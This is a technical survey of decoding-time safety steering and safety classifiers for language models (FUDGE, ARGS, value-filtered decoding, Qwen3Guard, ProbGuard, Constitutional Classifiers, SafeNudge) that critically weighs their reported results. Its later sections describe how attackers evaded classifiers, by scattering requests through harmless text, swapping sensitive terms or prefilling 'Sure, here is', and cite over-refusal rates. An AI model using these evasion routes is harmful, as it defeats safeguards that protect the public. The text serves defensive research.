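A poetry experiment shows why it helps to predict the end of a text. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of 154 Shakespeare couplets and asked for a second line with the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending. GPT-2 succeeded 44% of the time when steered by FUDGE, 21% after fine-tuning, and never on its own or with PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check 45% of the time. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the steered model wrote "pretty", so "clear" fell on the tenth.

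The lines were somewhat less grammatical than GPT-2's own. Yang and Klein also say FUDGE can't guarantee the trait, because the guard's predictions are approximate and the system considers only the large model's 200 most likely tokens.

Controlled Decoding applies the idea to human preferences. It uses a reward model's score as the outcome, so the value is the expected score. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to rate a finished answer. Mudgal and colleagues compared two ways of training the guard.

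The first, CD-FUDGE, compares the guard's estimate at each point with the finished answer's score. If answers are scored only as safe or unsafe, the target for the empty text in the example is 1 for some answers and 0 for others, and it takes many answers for the guard's estimate to settle near 0.406. CD-Q uses the averaging rule. Its target for the empty text is the average of the guard's current estimates for each possible next token, weighted by the large model's probabilities. It uses the real score as the target only at the end of the answer.

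CD-Q can learn from answers that another model wrote, but it needs the large model's probabilities during training, and a mistake about late tokens can spread back to earlier ones. Its predictions of answer length were much less noisy.

### Tokens or blocks

A trained guard can score each possible next token and apply the exponential formula. It can also score blocks of M tokens. The large model writes K versions of the next block, the guard scores each one, and the system keeps the best and repeats.

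Mudgal and colleagues found that scoring individual tokens hardly improved helpfulness and harmlessness, as rated by a larger model, while scoring blocks of tokens improved them substantially. Blocks of 32 tokens, the longest they tried, worked best. A likely reason is that the guards were noisy. Given two finished answers, the guards picked the one people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. One token usually changes the value very little, so errors of that size could easily hide the difference between two tokens.

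But block scoring can only choose among texts the large model has written. With four versions in the example, all four would begin with "Sure" 24% of the time, so the guard would have no refusal to pick.

The guard also worked on a larger model from the same family without retraining, which would save effort whenever a developer replaces the large model. But Mudgal and colleagues report inconsistent effects on safety and advise extreme caution in using such methods to improve it. Their main measure combined helpfulness and harmlessness, so scores could rise because answers became more helpful without becoming safer.

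In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) also learn the value from answers that the unchanged large model writes. They report results comparable to choosing the best of 128 finished answers, with less computation.

### Steering with reward models

Ready-made reward models are easy to find, so several systems use one as the guard and skip the value function. In ARGS, by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), the system takes the large model's k most likely tokens, adds each one to the text and has the reward model score the result. It then picks the token with the highest total:

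score(v) = p(v) + w · r(v)

Here r(v) is the reward for the text ending in v, and w is the steering strength. If we use the example's values as rewards, "Sure" scores 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.69 at w = 0.5, while at w = 1 they score 0.90 and 1.18. The choice therefore changes from "Sure" to "Sorry" at some strength between 0.5 and 1.

ARGS raised the average reward by about 20% on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. This is weak evidence that the answers improved, because the same reward model both steered and scored them. GPT-4 rated ARGS's answers at least as good as the unsteered ones 64% of the time. When w was too large, the answers became less coherent, and even the average reward fell.

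More fundamentally, the reward model has only learned to rate complete answers, so it has no sound basis for rating "Sure" or half a sentence. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) identifies this as a cause of poor steering and proposes training the reward model on partial answers, which worked better than ARGS in its tests. It also shows that computing a token-by-token rule equivalent to ordinary preference training is intractable, so even a well-trained guard of this kind is a compromise.

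Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid scoring fragments by building the reward out of token scores from the start:

r(x, y) = Σ log p_r(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Here p_r is a second language model. Its training uses ordinary pairs of answers and adjusts the token scores until the preferred answer has the higher total. During generation, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities, raising the guard's to a power that sets the steering strength:

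q(v) ∝ p(v) · p_r(v)^(1/β)

This resembles DExperts without the anti-expert, except that the guard is trained to rank answers rather than imitate good ones. The guard scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass. When GPT-4 compared answers from GenARM and ARGS, it preferred GenARM's 65% of the time and ARGS's 26% of the time.

In *GenARM*, a 7-billion-parameter guard gave a 70-billion-parameter model more than 70% of the improvement that preference training would have given it on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. Its main experiments measured general quality, helpfulness and harmlessness, but not resistance to jailbreaks. *UniARM* (2026) extends the approach to several goals at once.

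*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which scores whole segments. The large model writes until its prediction of the next token becomes uncertain, which often marks the start of a new idea. The reward model then scores everything up to that point. The system always accepts the segment if the score reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the lower the score, the less likely the system is to accept the segment. After a rejection, the large model generates a new segment. The threshold rises as the answer gets longer.

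Li and colleagues argue that reward models are accurate on such complete segments, so their scores approximate the value function and there is no need to train a separate guard. *TreeBoN* (2024) disputes this for answers longer than 128 tokens. It found that the reward for the first third of such an answer had little correlation with the reward for the full answer, even when the segments were complete.

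Higher rewards did not make answers much safer. On Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the average reward on HH-RLHF from 5.05 to 12.49, but attack success on AdvBench fell only from 71% to 63%. On Llama-7B it fell from 100% to 93%.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested ARGS with a much newer reward model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ARGS cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer from 54.0% to 43.1%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 6.0% to 4.0%. SSD's safety-trained guard stopped far more of these attacks in a similar test, so a guard that predicts general approval seems to be a poor substitute for one trained on safety.

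### Value-filtered decoding

The exponential rule has another drawback, which is that it changes harmless answers. If one harmless word has a value of 0.95 and another 0.99, steering at λ = 10 shifts the odds between them by almost 50%, even though neither needed correcting. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding, which they published in May 2026, to leave such words alone. It removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

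q(v) = p(v) / Z if V(v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is now the total probability of the tokens that pass. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the large model's own among distributions that use only those tokens. The table applies each rule to the same three tokens.

| Rule | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| FUDGE (multiply by the value) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
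| Reweighting, λ = 2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Reweighting, λ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| ARGS, w = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filtering, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Filtering, c = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With c at 0.5, "Sorry" is twice as likely as "The", as in the large model. The expected value rises from 0.41 to 0.89, compared with 0.66 for reweighting at λ = 2.

If the guard's value estimates were exact, the filter could never make the large model less safe on average. The current value is the average of the values after each possible next token, so removing the tokens with the lowest values cannot lower the average. Einbinder and colleagues extend this argument backwards from the last token to the first.

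In practice, the system scores only tokens that the large model draws, not the whole vocabulary. The large model draws one token as usual, and the system keeps it if its value is high enough. Otherwise the large model draws up to 39 more, each of which needs more computation, and the system takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value. When the large model is very confident, this fallback may have only one token to choose from. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.99, all 40 draws will be "Sure" about two-thirds of the time, and the system will write it however low its value is.

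### A limit on needless interventions

The main theorem concerns answers that would have been safe anyway. The filter changes such an answer if the value dips below c at any point, even briefly. For true values, the share of safe answers that this affects is at most

c/(1 − c) × the mean of (1 − p)/p over safe answers

where p is the probability that the large model's answer to a given prompt is safe. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 2.8% at c = 0.2.

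The mean equals the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones, because prompts with a high p produce more of the safe answers and so get more weight. If 90% of answers are safe overall, the limit at c = 0.5 is therefore 11%, however much p varies between prompts.

The proof follows a single answer as it grows and tracks the quantity

S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

At the start V equals p, so S is 1. S rises as the answer begins to look unsafe. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. Each new token therefore multiplies S by P(token | unsafe) / P(token | safe). Among safe answers, each token appears with probability P(token | safe), so the average multiplier is the sum of P(token | unsafe) over all tokens, which is 1. S is therefore a martingale among safe answers, meaning that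 its expected next value is always its current value.

Ville's inequality says that a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching L. The value falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the chance of that is at most c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p. Averaging over safe answers gives the theorem. The inequality covers the whole answer, so the limit doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

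The limit is useful only when most answers are safe. In the three-token example, p is 0.406, and at c = 0.5 the formula gives a limit above 100%. The filter would change about a third of the safe answers, the ones that start with "Sure" and turn out harmless. The theorem also puts no limit on how many unsafe answers get through.

### When the guard only estimates the value

A real guard only estimates the true values, and its estimates need not average out from one token to the next. If it underrates the safety of medical answers, for instance, the filter may interrupt far more safe ones than the formula allows.

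Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by choosing the threshold, c, from data with a method called conformal risk control. They collect safe answers that the guard was not trained on and record the lowest value it gives at any point in each one. They then choose the highest c that would have interrupted at most a chosen share, α, of these answers, with a small correction for sample size. They used roughly 860 safe answers from HH-RLHF, so with α = 5%, at most 42 answers can have a lowest value below c.

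On average, the filter will then interrupt no more than 5% of new safe answers. This holds for any guard, but a bad one needs a lower threshold and so catches fewer harmful answers. The guarantee also depends on new prompts resembling those in the sample, which would not be true of prompts written to fool the guard. In the experiments, the measured rate stayed close to α.

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that filtering tolerates errors better than reweighting. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1, reweighting can misplace up to 10% of the probability at λ = 2 and up to 46% at λ = 10. The filter can err only when a token's value lies within 0.1 of the threshold.

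Larger errors can reverse the comparison. Suppose the guard rates "Sure" at 0.51 when its true value is 0.2. The filter at c = 0.5 then allows "Sure", and the token's probability rises from 0 to 0.70. Reweighting raises it from 0.36 to 0.52 at λ = 2, and only from 0.001 to 0.03 at λ = 10. The filter ignores how far a token's score is above the threshold, so it treats a barely acceptable "Sure" and a clearly safe "Sorry" alike.

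### How the guard learns

The guard in these experiments is a three-layer network attached to the large model. It reads the large model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes after each token, and returns a single score. For Mistral-7B, the guard has about 34 million parameters, less than half a percent of the large model's size. It can be this small because the large model has already done most of the text processing. The drawbacks are that the operator needs access to the large model's internals, and that the guard may miss a danger that those internals don't reflect.

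For HH-RLHF, the large model wrote 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the guard learned to predict that label from every point in the answer, as in FUDGE. The training gave unsafe answers more weight because they were rarer, and penalised sudden jumps in the score between neighbouring tokens.

The guard ranks answers well. In the first quarter of an answer, it gives a random safe answer a higher score than a random unsafe one about 95% of the time. But its scores are poor probabilities, with an average calibration error of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on dataset and position in the answer, so the theorem's formula would be unreliable without the calibration step. On BeaverTails, another collection of prompts, the guard also missed 47% of unsafe answers in the first quarter at a cut-off of 0.5.

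### Results and the effect of noise

Einbinder and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma 4 model as the large models, with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of these prompts ask plainly for something harmful, without a jailbreak.

They compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS, using their own guard for all four methods. They also ran CARDS one token at a time instead of in segments. The tests therefore fairly compare ways to use a score, but they don't show how well the original systems would have done.

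One experiment added random noise to the guard's estimates. The noise level is a multiple of how much the estimates normally vary within an answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge rated harmless, with a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 points.

| Prompts | Method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (84% unsteered) | Filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
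| | Controlled Decoding | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (76%) | Filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| | Controlled Decoding | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails (86%) | Filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| | Controlled Decoding | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and Einbinder and colleagues present this as evidence of its robustness. But most of its lead existed before they added any noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points at the highest noise level, while Controlled Decoding lost none.

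The settings also favour the filter. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest strength in the study, where a token with a value of 1 gains at most 22% in odds over one with a value of 0. Steering that weak has little effect on safety, so there is little for noise to disrupt. The filter ran at α = 45% on HH-RLHF, 65% on BeaverTails and 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF, so on PKU-SafeRLHF it could interrupt up to 85% of the safe answers. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to match the two methods on the average value that each enforces. A comparison at equal harmlessness, or at equal similarity to the unsteered answers, would have tested the effect of noise more clearly.

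### What extra safety costs

The allowance α matters a great deal. These figures, also in percent, are for the filter without added noise:

| α | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 85 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 47.5 | 64 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 69 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 48 |
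| 65% | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31 | 92.5 | 51.0 | 31 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 42.0 | 13 | 95.0 | 47.0 | 15 |

At α = 5%, the answers were no safer than without steering, even though the filter changed 17% of all answers on HH-RLHF. Safe answers can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. This is probably because a low threshold removes only the worst tokens, and the large model then produces the same content with other tokens.

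The filter produces clear gains once it is allowed to interrupt a quarter to a half of the safe answers. Some of those interruptions will only reword an answer harmlessly, so the filter damages fewer safe answers than that share suggests. Helpfulness fell by 8 to 10 points between the lowest and highest settings. Part of that drop is unavoidable because the judge is instructed to count giving requested criminal advice as helpful and refusing to give it as unhelpful.

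Einbinder and colleagues also plotted harmlessness against helpfulness and against similarity to the unsteered answer, varying each method's strength. The filter had a clear advantage in similarity on all three sets of prompts. Its trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness was about as good as the other methods' or sometimes better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The advantage in similarity came mainly from safe answers, where the other methods kept intervening. On unsafe answers, all the methods performed about equally.

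Some of the gap may come from how the methods choose tokens. The filter keeps the token the large model sampled unless that token fails the test, so many answers stay word for word the same. ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, so its text would differ from randomly sampled text even if the guard had no influence.

Changing a single token can make an answer safer or more harmful. Asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the unsteered model warned that tampering without "permission" is illegal and then gave a step-by-step guide. The filter replaced that word with "authorization", and the answer then advised against trying. In another case, the unsteered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb. The filter changed one word in the refusal, and the answer went on to describe the device "for educational purposes". The safety theorem rules out such harm only on average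 and only for true values.

The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the answers used to train the guard and decided whether the steered answers were safe. The guard will have learned the judge's mistakes along with its good judgments, and both can raise its safety score. For example, the judge is instructed to label any answer with an explicit slur unsafe, even if it quotes the word to condemn it, so avoiding such quotations would count as a gain in safety. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 answers, or 91.4%, after revising its instructions to match human labels more closely. An error rate of nearly 9% is large next to gains of 6 to 18 points, especially if the guard has learned to exploit the same errors. A different judge, or human raters who had no part in labelling the training data, could show how much of the improvement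 is real.

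## Classifiers that block, stop or redirect an answer

A system can use a guard's estimate of how safe an answer will be to block the answer rather than steer it. It compares the estimate with a threshold and withholds the answer if the estimate is too low. Safety filters work this way, and they differ mainly in whether they act on the prompt, on the finished answer, or while the large model is still writing.

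### Labelling prompts and finished answers

Later guard classifiers followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model trained to label prompts and answers according to a written safety policy. Llama Guard needs only the text, so it can guard any large model, including one whose token probabilities the operator can't see.

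Researchers usually score classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores, multiplied by 100, from two rounds of tests. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language-model team, ran the first on English text, and Liu, Miao and colleagues ran the second on a somewhat larger collection.

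| Classifier | Parameters | Prompts, 2025 | Answers, 2025 | Prompts, 2026 | Answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | not tested | not tested | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| DT-Guard | 4 billion | not tested | not tested | 88.6 | 87.0 |

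Classifiers have clearly improved since Llama Guard, and small ones can perform well. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 88.1 on prompts and 82.0 on answers in the 2025 tests, well above Llama Guard 4, a model 20 times larger.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful, so Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". To assign this label, Qwen split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and texts on which the pair disagreed were marked controversial. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a set of prompts with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scores 68.8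 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

The 2025 averages use the better mode for each test set. Liu, Miao and colleagues say they did the same for the classifiers they compared, but they give Qwen3Guard 61.7 and 68.5 on two permissive sets, where Qwen reports 82.8 and 81.3 in loose mode. With Qwen's figures, Qwen3Guard would average 88.5 on prompts, about the same as DT-Guard. That would still be a good result for DT-Guard, which is half the size of Qwen3Guard.

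F1 also doesn't predict performance on real traffic well, because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful text than ordinary use does. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found that WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, correctly labelled 89.1% of harmful prompts and 91.7% of harmless ones. At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, WildGuard would catch 89 of them and block about 8,300 harmless prompts. Everyday prompts are probably easier to label than those in the test, but a general-purpose filter needs an error rate on harmless text far below 8.3%.

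### Stopping an answer midway

If a filter checks only finished answers, the user has to wait until the whole answer is generated. Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version, which has a small classification layer that labels each token as it is generated. Qwen reports that this version is only modestly less accurate than the one that classifies complete text. However, the system can't take back text the user has already read.

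Streaming classifiers are harder to train because people usually label whole answers, not single tokens. One option is to mark where an answer turns harmful and teach the classifier to react there. *StreamGuard*, the system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), instead learns to predict how harmful the likely continuations are. In the paper's tests, it intervened in time more often and missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable classifier trained on marked boundaries.

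### ProbGuard: a forecast from the first ten tokens

ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) uses the large model's token probabilities to predict how likely an answer is to end up unsafe. To train it, the researchers had a large model write the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer, then complete that opening 16 times by random sampling. A judge model labelled each completed answer, and the share labelled unsafe became the training target for that opening. This share estimates one minus the value function.

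Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. These estimates typically differed from those based on 128 samples by 0.07, and 3.6% of openings switched between safe and unsafe.

At each step, ProbGuard receives the large model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. It translates each token into one or more pieces from its own vocabulary, much as AlignBeam does. It then looks up the embedding of each piece, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and averages the embeddings if there are several pieces. Finally, it adds up the 50 results, weighted by probability:

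z = Σ p(v) · e(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities sum to one, and e(v) is its embedding. If the large model gives "Sure" 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.2, the guard receives a blend that is mostly "Sure" with some "Sorry". A classifier that reads only the text would receive only "Sure". SecDecoding similarly looks for refusal words that became more likely, but not likely enough to appear.

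Huang, Yao and colleagues compared ProbGuard's forecasts with the sampled shares for three large models and three sets of prompts, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two. For Qwen3-8B on one set, ProbGuard scored 0.014, a typical error of about 0.12. The best of the 13 other methods, Qwen3Guard's streaming version, scored 0.115, a typical error of about 0.34. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set.

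The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict this quantity, while most of its rivals were trained to label text. The researchers' experiment also suggests that the probabilities contribute less than the training target does. When they trained the same guard on tokens instead of probabilities, its Brier score in that example was 0.016, barely worse than the 0.014 with probabilities. The difference was larger on Llama3-8B, at 0.029 compared with 0.023.

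They then used the forecast to stop jailbreaks after ten tokens. They applied six attacks to 100 requests from each of two collections, with Qwen3-8B as the large model and GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives attack success rates.

| Guard | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 2.8% |
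| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0.7% |

ProbGuard let through 5 of the 600 AdvBench attacks, compared with 22 for Llama Guard 3. On HarmBench the counts were 4 and 7, a difference that could easily be chance. The streaming classifier was at a disadvantage because it normally keeps checking after the tenth token.

More importantly, every request in this test was harmful, and the main results don't include a false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of ProbGuard's lead comes from better forecasts rather than from stopping answers more readily.

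The model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists four possible responses to ProbGuard's score: continue, stop, redirect or regenerate. It also recommends combining ProbGuard with a check of the finished answer in high-risk uses, and testing ProbGuard further in languages other than English.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of classifiers built only to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. The list allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

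A language model without safety training turns this list into requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms, then train two classifiers on the collection. One reads the prompt. The other reads the answer and predicts at every token whether the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the prediction passes a threshold.

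Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on all ten of its test questions. About 183 actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success relied on a bug that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

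But that version was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, restricted to chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers. With the broader list of weapons, the improved method flagged about 1.74% of traffic. The human attackers never targeted the improved classifiers, so the strongest evidence of robustness is for the earlier version rather than the one with the lowest refusal rate.

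The study also measures the effect of the classifiers separately from that of refusal training. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and ordinary refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

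### Judging the prompt and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had found that they could get past the two classifiers by scattering a request through a long harmless text, or by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. These tricks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%, but a better trick might reduce the score less.

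The new classifier reads the prompt together with the answer so far. The final version also has a linear probe as a first stage. The probe uses little compute and calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the large model as that model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

The table covers four rounds of attacks by paid testers. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it gets at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

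| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the single vulnerability found in it is too little evidence to establish that. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence for judging prompt and answer together is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system.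 The rounds also differed in the model under attack and, in some cases, in the questions and rewards.

Testers in the last round found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The paid testers who attacked the third system found none either, but experts outside that programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The result for the final system therefore shows only that these testers found no universal jailbreak in this amount of time.

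The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own figure for the older design is 0.073%. They don't report how many of the flagged requests were harmful, so the classifiers wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of requests.

The probe also differs from ProbGuard in what it predicts. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one later becomes dangerous. ProbGuard should give that paragraph a risk of about 0.5 if half of its continuations are unsafe. Cunningham and colleagues want their probe to score the paragraph as harmless, so their training gives most weight to the tokens where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. They also average its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word is less likely to trigger a flag. A steering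 system needs a forecast like ProbGuard's because it has to choose between continuations before any harm appears. A system that can only stop the answer works better if it waits for harm to appear, since stopping earlier could cut off an answer that would have been harmless.

### What a verdict gains and loses

A classifier's verdicts are easy to audit. The operator can log every flagged conversation, have people review a sample and count the mistakes. Anthropic can report a refusal rate on real traffic because every refusal is a separate event. Steering is harder to audit because it may change a few words in thousands of answers, and someone would have to compare each answer with an unsteered version to find the damage.

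A classifier is also easy to update. Anthropic could write a new constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude. Qwen3Guard's users can change policy by switching modes. Classifiers that read only text don't need access to logits, although ProbGuard and Anthropic's probe do need information from the large model.

But a classifier's verdict can't improve an answer. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A good reply names the combinations to avoid and leaves out details that would help someone make a poisonous gas on purpose. If the large model's draft includes those details, a classifier can only allow or block the whole draft. Steering could in principle lead the model to the better reply.

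A mistaken refusal also denies the user the whole answer. Anthropic's filter refuses only one request in 2,000, so the harm is small even if every refusal is wrong, but that filter covers only a few unusual subjects. A filter that also covers crime, medicine, sex and insults will receive many more borderline requests. In the AlignBeam comparison, Llama Guard refused over a third of a set of difficult harmless prompts.

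These drawbacks have led researchers to look for alternatives to refusal. *PGuard* (2026), a streaming guard that reads the large model's internal state, leaves the operator to decide what to do when it flags an answer, and names that decision as a subject for further research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using their classifier's signal in token sampling, which would make it a steering guard.

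### A hidden correction

*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents SafeNudge, which uses a classifier to trigger a hint to the model instead of a refusal. The classifier is a small network that reads the large model's internal state after each token. If it detects an unsafe answer, the system inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, in which the model apologises for what it was about to write and promises a safe version. The system then repeats the last few words of the answer so the text continues smoothly.

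The test used 260 AdvBench requests and forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Llama Guard classified the resulting answers as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | "Uncensored" version |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing tokens the classifier flags | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| SafeNudge | 25.0% | 72.3% |

SafeNudge prevented more than half of the unsafe answers on the ordinary model but few on the version without refusal training. This is expected, because the hint only reminds the large model to be safe and can't teach it how. Removing flagged tokens, a method close to value-filtered decoding, worked about as well as SafeNudge on the version without refusal training. But it made the ordinary model's answers to harmful requests much less fluent, with a perplexity of 20.2, compared with 6.6 for SafeNudge and 5.4 without any defence.

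SafeNudge lowered the ordinary model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 0.61 to 0.55. Fonseca and colleagues define a model as safe if no partial answer ever exceeds a chosen level of risk, but their system can guarantee this only with a perfect classifier. In practice, it makes at most one correction per answer, so it can't correct the model again if the answer becomes unsafe a second time.

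### Advice before the answer

Guardian-as-an-Advisor, by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, uses a guard model called GuardAdvisor to give the large model a hint before it starts answering. GuardAdvisor reads the prompt and produces a label and a short explanation. If the label indicates a problem, the system puts the explanation in front of the prompt and passes the combined text to the large model, which can refuse, answer in part or answer in full.

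After ordinary training on more than 200,000 examples, GuardAdvisor recognised 97.8% of harmful prompts but only 69.0% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels when the explanations matched them, raised recognition of harmless prompts to 95.1% but lowered recognition of harmful ones to 86.0%. Missing about one harmful prompt in seven would make a hard filter weak, but here the large model still has its own refusal training when GuardAdvisor gives no warning.

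Huang, Zhuang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the advice on two kinds of harmless prompt. A judge model preferred the advised answer 63% of the time when the prompt contained typos or other noise, and 69% of the time when the prompt called for honesty about the model's limits. The researchers did not measure how often an advised model still answers a harmful request, so their claim that the method keeps models safe while reducing refusals rests on two worked examples and the accuracy of the labels. A jailbreak that can override a model's training might also override a paragraph of advice.

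### C-SafeGen: what the guarantee covers

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) is closer to steering, because it rewrites the answer piece by piece. It divides the text into "claims", which usually end at a full stop or a new line, and a classifier checks each claim as soon as it is complete. If the claim looks unsafe, the system deletes it and has the large model write another. If the model gets stuck, the system adds random noise to the model's memory of the text to produce more varied attempts.

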